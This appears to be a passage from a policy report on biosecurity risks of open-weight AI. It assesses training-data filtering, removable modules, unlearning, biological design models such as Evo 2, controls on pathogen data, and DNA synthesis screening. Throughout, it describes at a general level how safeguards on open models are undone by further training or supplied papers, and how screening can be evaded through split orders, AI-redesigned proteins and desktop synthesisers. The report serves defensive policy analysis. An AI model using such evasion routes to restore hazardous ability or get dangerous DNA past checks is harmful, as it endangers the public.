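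Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it learns virology in the same way as any other subject in that text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples to shape how the model answers and when it refuses. Post-training changes the model's answers but leaves the knowledge from pretraining in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that called this change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

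This is why gpt-oss was about as capable after OpenAI's researchers removed its safeguards. Such safeguards can also fail by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) warns that a company that trains an open model further on its own harmless documents may weaken the model's refusals.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from Britain's AISI and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from the unfiltered data, and the others from filtered versions of it.

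The researchers started with biology papers that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had a language model extract technical terms that are rare in ordinary writing, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. More than 91% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further review. The researchers could either discard the rest or send it to a small classifier, a program they had trained on about 198,000 examples to tell the stand-in material from other biology. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

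The stronger filter in the table below discarded every flagged document. The weaker one did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, when the training data included more scientific text.

| | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed in the main phase | None | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed in the final phase | None | 5.0% | 9.4% |
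| Dangerous-biology questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| The same subject, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Broad knowledge test | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology, because models can often eliminate wrong answers without knowing the subject. The researchers had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original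 test.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The stronger filter lowered the score on the broad knowledge test by 1.7 points, and the weaker one had almost no effect. But the researchers trained these models only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original biology questions, and they acknowledge that other open models of similar size are more capable.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the papers used to define the filter, about 305 million tokens in all. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

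Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of earlier research, but Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more, and they think the main obstacle would be getting good training material. The papers and test questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. That would stop most individuals, but it might not stop the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test, who could then share the restored model.

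The researchers also found a weakness that could be exploited without further training. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave each question to the models twice, once alone and once with the relevant summary attached. The filtered models did well when given the summary, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training. An open model connected to a search engine could therefore regain some of what the filter removed.

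O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for a fact has little need for the model. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding and combining many facts. In the study of novices working at a computer, those with models did far better than those with only the internet. However, those models had learned biology, and nobody has shown how much a filtered model with a search engine would help the same people.

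### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences. A filter that removes whole documents must either lose the rest of the article or let those sentences through. Models can learn from such small fragments, as when OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was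 about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

The result is encouraging because medicine and biology overlap a lot, as dangerous and useful virology do. Rathi and Radford also found that the effect grew with model size. But they tested only one boundary, and the line between medicine and biology is probably easier to draw than the line between designing a vaccine and making a virus more dangerous.

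### Confining the risk to a removable part

Filtering leaves a developer with one model that lacks virology. If the developer also wants a complete model for vetted scientists, it has to train a second one, which is very expensive at the frontier. Researchers at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic have proposed getting both from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. A layer then works as follows:

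output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if its module is present and 0 if the developer has removed it.

The developer labels the training data by subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module are active. The module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, the core learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it learns to work with or without modules. Most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the virology module, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights.

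Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. For a given subject it is

training the ordinary model needs to do as well as the altered one ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model. A ratio of 0.5 means it predicts that text only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a small trial on children's stories, the researchers removed certain topics and then tried to restore them with a little further training.

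| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with a separate model for each case | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 reflects more forgetting than it may seem to, because a model that can write one children's story can write most of another. The modules were meant to match filtering, and they did almost exactly as well.

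The researchers repeated the experiment with an 800-million-parameter model and real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in an uncommon programming language. The modules again roughly matched filtering. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods left a wider gap on the removed subjects in larger models, while performance on the other subjects stayed close to normal. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, whereas larger ones learn more specialised material that a filtered model never sees.

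Modules did better than filtering when the labels were poor, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. With half the labels missing, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

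Amodei's July post for Anthropic mentioned the AE Studio work as a promising way to make open models safer. The method would also suit Anthropic's business, since the company could sell the complete model to vetted users. But the evidence does not yet support a product. The attempt to restore the removed subjects used about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined effort to recover some of the ability. They ran the two largest sizes only once. They also measured how well the models predicted text. This is a useful guide to ability, but it does not show whether someone could get practical help from the models. They do not know how post-training would affect the separation.

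### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Other researchers have tried "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a model that already has it. This would be much cheaper than retraining the model, but it has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, 13 million tokens of further training on biology undid a leading unlearning method, whereas undoing the effect of data filtering took 85 to 92 million. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that very small amounts of further training, even on unrelated material, have undone some of the best unlearning methods.

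Researchers have also tried to train models directly for tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives when someone modifies the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier methods usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It was weak against further training, but unlike filtering, it stopped the model from using biology papers that the researchers gave it. Combining it with filtering worked best overall, but no defence held when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it papers.

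Comparisons between methods are also unreliable because teams have tended to choose their own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) tried to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. A shared test will make it harder for a developer to call a safeguard robust after trying only weak attacks on it.

### Filters in released models

Many developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, say they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked that it worked. Developers also differ in what they filter. The developer of Beam reported in November 2026 that it had removed sexual content and personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future training (*Beam Model Technical Report*). The exclusions are clearer for biological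 design models, since the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out sets of viral sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

The most informative case among language models is gpt-oss. OpenAI reported in its model card that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data, using filters built for GPT-4o. Yet after OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss harmful further training, it still roughly matched o3 on some biology tests. The filter may have been too narrow, or ordinary biology may have been enough for those tests. Outsiders cannot tell how much the filter achieved, because OpenAI did not publish a version trained on unfiltered data. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported trying harmful further training before release.

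### What a filter can miss

The strongest objection to filtering is that much of the help an attacker needs is with ordinary laboratory work, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and working out why an experiment failed. A filter aimed at dangerous virology leaves all of this in place. Filtering therefore limits a model's ability to explain facts more than its ability to troubleshoot, and troubleshooting may matter more. A developer could remove this material as well, but the model would then be of little use to the scientists whom open release is supposed to benefit.

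Even a narrower filter removes harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents in testing, but 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. A much more selective setting would have removed only 0.9% of documents in the main phase of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists filtering errors and damage to data quality among the method's drawbacks. An honest virologist can partly make up for the lost knowledge by giving the model papers to read, but an attacker can do the same.

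A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents would let through 20,000 out of a million, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so the same error rate could become more dangerous as models grow. Training on another model's answers could also bring back knowledge that a filter removed, if Anthropic's findings about copied abilities are right.

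Larger models may also infer what the filter removed. A model that has learned genetics, biochemistry and immunology, and can reason about a problem for an hour, might work out a missing fact much as a good scientist would. The finding that filtering works better on larger models seems to count against this, but it comes from models that predicted text without reasoning at length. The largest had 5 billion parameters. Even O'Brien's models were only about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters.

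### What would move the line

The existing experiments justify filtering in any open model with serious ability in biology, because filtering takes little computing and makes tampering harder. They do not yet justify publishing a model that its developer would otherwise withhold. Someone would first have to repeat them at about the size of that model. A reasonable minimum would be 100 billion parameters, with the usual post-training for reasoning and using tools. Modular training would make the comparison easier, since the same run produces a model with and without the virology module.

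The tests would also need to measure more than recall. Recall questions show whether a filter removed facts, but a release decision depends on whether people get further with the model than without it. Testers should give the filtered model a search engine and the relevant papers, let a well-funded team try to restore the missing knowledge, and then measure how much the model helps with troubleshooting and laboratory work. They should also ask working virologists and vaccine researchers what help they lost because of the filtering.

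The filtered model could retain some knowledge of virology and still pass, as long as it gave an attacker no more help, after all that effort, than the tools available on a fixed date. A developer could publish a model that passed, even if the complete version had reached a threshold such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, and keep the complete version for vetted users. If a well-funded team could restore the missing ability for less than the cost of training a comparable model, the developer should judge the release by the restored version.

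## AI models that design proteins and genomes

Some biological design models predict properties of a protein or genetic sequence, such as how a protein will fold, what it will bind to or how a mutation would affect it. Others propose new sequences with a property the user wants, for example an enzyme that survives heat. Several arguments about open chatbots apply differently to these models.

A chatbot can learn to refuse requests because it has learned what they mean. A design model takes in a sequence or a target and returns another sequence or a score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such a model cannot refuse because it cannot interpret the user's intent. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Filtering its output is also hard. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that content filters are poorly suited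 to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities made most of them. The models are usually small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters, and even the largest training runs used about a hundredth of the computing a frontier language model needs. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of computing would therefore miss nearly all of them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for language models would fit these tools poorly.

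Many journals and funders expect scientists to share their data and tools. In Epoch AI's count of biological AI models, developers had released the weights of about 23%, the code to run 58% and the training data for 46%. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a scientist's notes on the International AI Safety Report, says that most biological AI tools are already open-weight, which seems too strong given Epoch AI's larger count.

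That difference may not matter much for a small model. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent model. Withholding the weights is a real barrier when the model is a chatbot that was very expensive to train, but it may delay someone by only a few weeks if a university trained the model cheaply on public data.

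### Evo 2 and the designed phages

The best-known genome model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, built with Nvidia and several universities. It was trained on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA, including over 128,000 whole genomes, from bacteria to plants and people. The developers said in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that they were sharing the data, code and weights, which made Evo 2 fully open source. It was the largest such model in biology when it first appeared in February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). *Nature* published the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), in March 2026.

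In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that genome models had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to ScienceBlog, 16 of the designs worked when the researchers built them, a success rate of about 5.6%, which implies that they tested roughly 285. The 16 phages killed their target bacteria and left unrelated strains alone, and several were more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates (BlueDot Impact, *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*, 2025). Doctors already use natural phages against some infections that resist antibiotics, so the result could be medically useful.

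The models could not say in advance which 16 would work, which is why scientists still have to build and test what a model proposes. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological* reports that the Evo 2 team considers this a major obstacle, because making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. How much it holds people back depends on the success rate and on how many designs they can afford to test. If each design has the same independent chance *r* of working, then:

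chance that at least one of *n* designs works = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At the phage team's success rate, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have a 68% chance of finding at least one that worked, and testing 50 would raise the chance to 94%. If only one design in 10,000 worked, a laboratory would have to test about 7,000 for a 50% chance.

The phage work shows that a model can write a working whole viral genome that does not exist in nature, but not that it can do this for a virus that infects people. The phages had tiny genomes and natural relatives that biologists have studied for decades, and because bacteria grow overnight in a dish, the team could test hundreds of designs. The traits that would make a human virus dangerous, such as how easily it spreads between people, depend on the whole body and on how people live. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen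 Data of Concern* that the complexity of cells and organisms makes it difficult to predict such traits from a genome alone. A designer of a human virus would probably have a much lower success rate and no quick way to measure it.

That is a reason for doubt about present models but not a permanent limit. Still, nothing published in 2026 appears to be as large an advance over the phages as the phages were over earlier work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its spring 2026 survey. One example is Evo2HiC, made by a different team from Evo 2's, which accounts for how DNA folds inside the cell nucleus and runs about 500 times faster than Evo 2.

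The number of people who can use the tools may be changing faster than the tools themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, discusses how general AI agents may reduce the expertise a user needs. Someone who works through a closed agent still has to get past its refusals, but someone who runs an uncensored open model with an open design tool faces no refusals from either.

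### Leaving the viruses out

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. This kind of data filtering is simpler than filtering text for a language model, because a genome in a database normally carries the name of its organism. As intended, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral proteins from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, which then performed noticeably worse on virus tests. Later work, which Bloomfield and colleagues summarise, indicates that further training can restore some of the ability that exclusion removes from an open model.

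As with a filtered language model, the developer should judge the release by what the model can do after someone restores what the filtering removed. Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers of some useful help. EvolutionaryScale published a smaller model for academic research and offers the main one through its own servers.

### What the surveys counted

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools. They found 1,131 tools, developed in 76 countries, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than half of the 57 had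 appeared in the previous 18 months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made widely known two of the index's results, that 23% of the leading tools (13 tools) had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those (8 tools) were fully open source. The second figure may partly reflect how the index scores tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that it rates them on maturity and availability as well as potential contribution to misuse, so being open presumably makes a tool more likely to be rated Red. The eight open tools are still a serious concern because nobody can withdraw them.

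The safety report's other much-quoted finding, that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, probably comes from Epoch AI's 2025 data. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Epoch AI's later survey of 1,196 models found almost the same share, 3.2%, or about 38 models. More than half of those were frontier language models, which the survey included because people use them for biology. Among all the other models, the share was 1.4%. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of this information and then checked by hand each model that appeared to have safeguards, so its count is more likely to be too low than too high.

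These low percentages are a poor measure of danger. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will bind hardly needs a safeguard, and about half of even the leading tools raised no immediate concern in the index. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 Red tools have effective protection, but outsiders cannot work this out because the index does not name the tools it rated and Epoch AI shares its data on safeguards only with people who have a legitimate interest. Both restrictions are presumably meant to avoid giving attackers a list of tools to use.

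### Controls on the most sensitive data

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds these models back more than a shortage of computing does. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report from the US National Academies, also says that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. Experiments that produce such data are expensive and need specialists, so the data may be easier to control than the models, which many people can train.

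Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made the case for doing so in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers endorsed treating a narrow band of biological data somewhat like health records. The preprint by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, which shares several authors with the *Science* paper, sorts data into five levels.

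| Level | Data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the data's holder manages and logs |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, including which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for the particular use |
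| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are worse in these ways than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse English health records, already works this way, but nobody has shown that it can support training large AI models.

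The rules would cover only new data, because public archives already hold enormous numbers of viral sequences that governments cannot recall, just as they cannot recall published weights. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it. These guarantees are a response to American committees that control access to human genetic data, which have sometimes taken months to decide and given obscure reasons. The rules would also bind private companies, unlike many earlier American rules on research.

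An open model is less worrying if the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to get. Its developer could publish the weights with fewer built-in safeguards, and anyone could use them for other work in biology. People who favour open weights therefore have some reason to support controls on data.

Whether the controls would work depends on the proposal's stated assumption that dangerous abilities will require scarce measurements of what viruses do, as well as plentiful sequences. Yet several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will multiply, and if larger models can generalise in this way, the levels would need revision. Researchers could test the assumption by training the same model with and without a given dataset. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* says nobody is doing the work needed to confirm that controls would buy time. Jaime Yassif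 of NTI says it is also an open question whether controls limited to human pathogens would be enough.

Some scientists worry that access controls could delay research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question about the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This answers most of the worry, but in early January 2020 few people could have said whether the new virus qualified. Vaccine designers had also relied on years of research into related coronaviruses, and an exemption that starts with the outbreak would come too late for that kind of work. Controls might also delay scientists who joined the effort in a hurry and didn't already have access.

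### Managed access to the tools

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum warned in a 2025 statement that biological models could make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. Scientists, biosecurity specialists and people in industry signed the statement. In a proposal for NTI, Carter and Butchello would divide these tools into four levels of risk and treat downloading a model differently from using it on someone else's servers.

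| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies | The same, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
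| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogens and new experiments on them | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to need it |

At level 2, an institutional email address and a plausible affiliation might be enough. At level 3, the developer would confirm the user's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, the developer would also check the project, for instance by looking at grant documents. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar scheme with three tiers, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering.

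Only level 1 models would be free for anyone to download, so the framework is stricter about openness than it may look. Evo 2 resembles the example for level 2. Carter and Butchello say that laboratory success with novel designs can justify a higher level, and the phage work provided such success, though the absence of some viruses from Evo 2's training data supports a lower one. Even so, Arc would probably have had to ask people to identify themselves before giving them the weights.

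The framework's licences would limit further sharing of downloaded tools at level 2 and forbid it at levels 3 and 4, but a licence cannot stop a determined user from passing on a copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Keeping the weights on a protected server, which Carter and Butchello mention as an option, would be safer for the few most dangerous tools.

### What scientists object to

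Science depends on other people being able to check a result. A researcher who can use a model only through its owner's servers cannot see why it gave an answer, and may be unable to repeat the work after the owner updates or closes it. Carter and Butchello accept the need for transparency and would treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access to the full model, though they suggest that reviewers may sometimes need only the code. Journals can also adapt to restricted access, as *Science* did when it published a Microsoft study on the screening of DNA orders even though some of the data and tools were available only to approved users. This arrangement lets known scientists replicate work reasonably well, but it does not allow the casual tinkering by strangers that has improved much open software. Owners of hosted tools would also need to keep old versions available.

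Money is a more practical difficulty. A university group that builds a model on a three-year grant seldom has staff to check users' identities after the grant ends, and hosting a model costs money every month. One small foundation that Carter and Butchello studied spent considerable time and legal fees just to work out suitable terms for sharing its datasets. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for computing and to set up shared platforms so that each group need not run its own. The cost should be manageable if only the riskiest tools need detailed checks, since just 13 of the 57 leading tools are in the index's Red class. Without outside funding, a group would have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

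The objection about poorer countries is harder to settle. A capable scientist at a new laboratory in Ghana or Bolivia may not have a well-known employer or a long list of publications. Carter and Butchello reply that open weights are of little use to people without powerful computers or programming skill, and that a free hosted tool could reach more of them. They also want flexible criteria, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions. This is a good reply for a scientist who needs answers from a model, but a weaker one for a scientist who wants to build on the model or has reason to fear that a foreign company or government will cut off the service.

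The choice of host therefore matters. American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers and staff to run such a platform. But scientists elsewhere might hesitate to depend on the US government, and some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An international body would be more likely to win their trust. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines for neglected and emerging diseases, has committed to a platform that would give broad, equitable access to its own biological AI tools.

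## Whether control of DNA synthesis can replace control of models

A dangerous design or a chatbot's advice does no harm until someone makes something with it, which requires materials. Advocates of openness therefore want governments to control access to laboratory materials instead of models. Howard suggested this in 2023, and it is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. If suppliers turned dangerous buyers away, what those buyers had downloaded would matter much less.

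Custom DNA is the obvious material to control. Christine Wormuth of NTI describes buying it as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points where governments might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost anyone engineering a pandemic pathogen would need synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows what the buyer wants to make as well as who they are, which an order for pipettes does not. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make at home, and only about 200 companies sell it. They are far easier to supervise than the people who download open models, since a single model can have millions of downloads a month.

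Support for screening DNA orders extends well beyond advocates of open models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA makers in signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a letter to American legislators. The letter, which GEN (2026) printed in full, says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". It does not propose relaxing controls on models in return. The following month, Microsoft and Anthropic took opposite sides over open weights, so supporters of screening can evidently still disagree about whether it is enough.

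### What suppliers check

To screen a DNA synthesis order, the supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and confirms that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. The letter's signers also want suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace an order that looked harmless when it arrived.

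DNA synthesis companies do the screening themselves. They began using screening software voluntarily in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. The consortium had 40 members from 10 countries by 2025, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (2025), a set of slides by James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience.

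Checking DNA sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their employers, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI's help, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. Even a small cost can deter a supplier, since the benefit goes to the public and rivals may skip the checks. Many suppliers also think the risk is low, because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

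### What gets past the checks

Some suppliers do not screen at all, and others do it badly. IFP's researchers report that one company sent a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome to their shared office without asking questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers would ship potentially dangerous sequences. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP says unpublished tests have since supported the general finding.

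A screener can also miss an order that looks harmless by itself. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole (王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing *Science*). The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio says that, because of recent technical advances, checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a central system to detect split orders. For this to work, companies would presumably have to share designs that their customers consider trade secrets.

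Desktop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so there is no order for a supplier to screen. Manufacturers can build checks into new machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says many older ones are already in use. IFP and Sentinel both say they know of nobody working full-time on securing them. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and screening does not cover those methods.

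AI-designed sequences are harder to recognise because a screening list can contain only what its compilers already know about. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade screening software in computer tests, a gap that the screening companies had largely patched by publication (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). Wittmann's team released the sensitive data only to applicants approved by IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation.

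The patch shows an advantage that screening has over safeguards in published weights. Software companies can send suppliers a fix, and the suppliers have good reason to install it. But patching will have to continue. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screening against fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design novel organisms, though it says this is well beyond what today's AI can do. Monrad and colleagues say that, because of AI agents, many screening systems may already be inadequate without further fixes. Screening works whichever model an attacker used, but better models can make it less effective.

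### What the law requires

Governments have long discussed compulsory screening, but IFP wrote in June 2026 that none had yet put a mandate into effect. The United States has since gone furthest, with a White House policy issued on November 5. The table gives the American position as of mid-November and other governments' positions as of June.

| Place | Compulsory now | Under way |
|---|---|---|
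| United States | Purchasing rules for federally funded life scientists, phased in until October 2027; nothing for the rest of the market | Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing; the 2024 guidance is voluntary | The government has named mandatory screening a priority |
| European Union | No EU-wide requirement | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening |
| China | No general mandate reported; leading companies have strengthened their checks voluntarily | IFP wants sustained talks with the government and industry |

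The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that was also tied to research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The new version is stricter. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software that NIST, the national standards agency, has verified. They must also confirm who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A new desktop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

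Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It came out 15 months after its deadline, and a future president could revise it. Drew Endy of Stanford also told *Science* that the funding NIST needs for its work was uncertain.

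Congress could extend screening to the whole market. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, which would require the Commerce Department to write regulations on DNA synthesis. H.R. 10197 followed in the House on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In mid-November NTI urged the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to start again. The large American DNA makers would support them, because they already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too.

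American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that bought better screening software because customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. However, foreign companies that sell only at home would not have this incentive.

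### What would remain if every model were open

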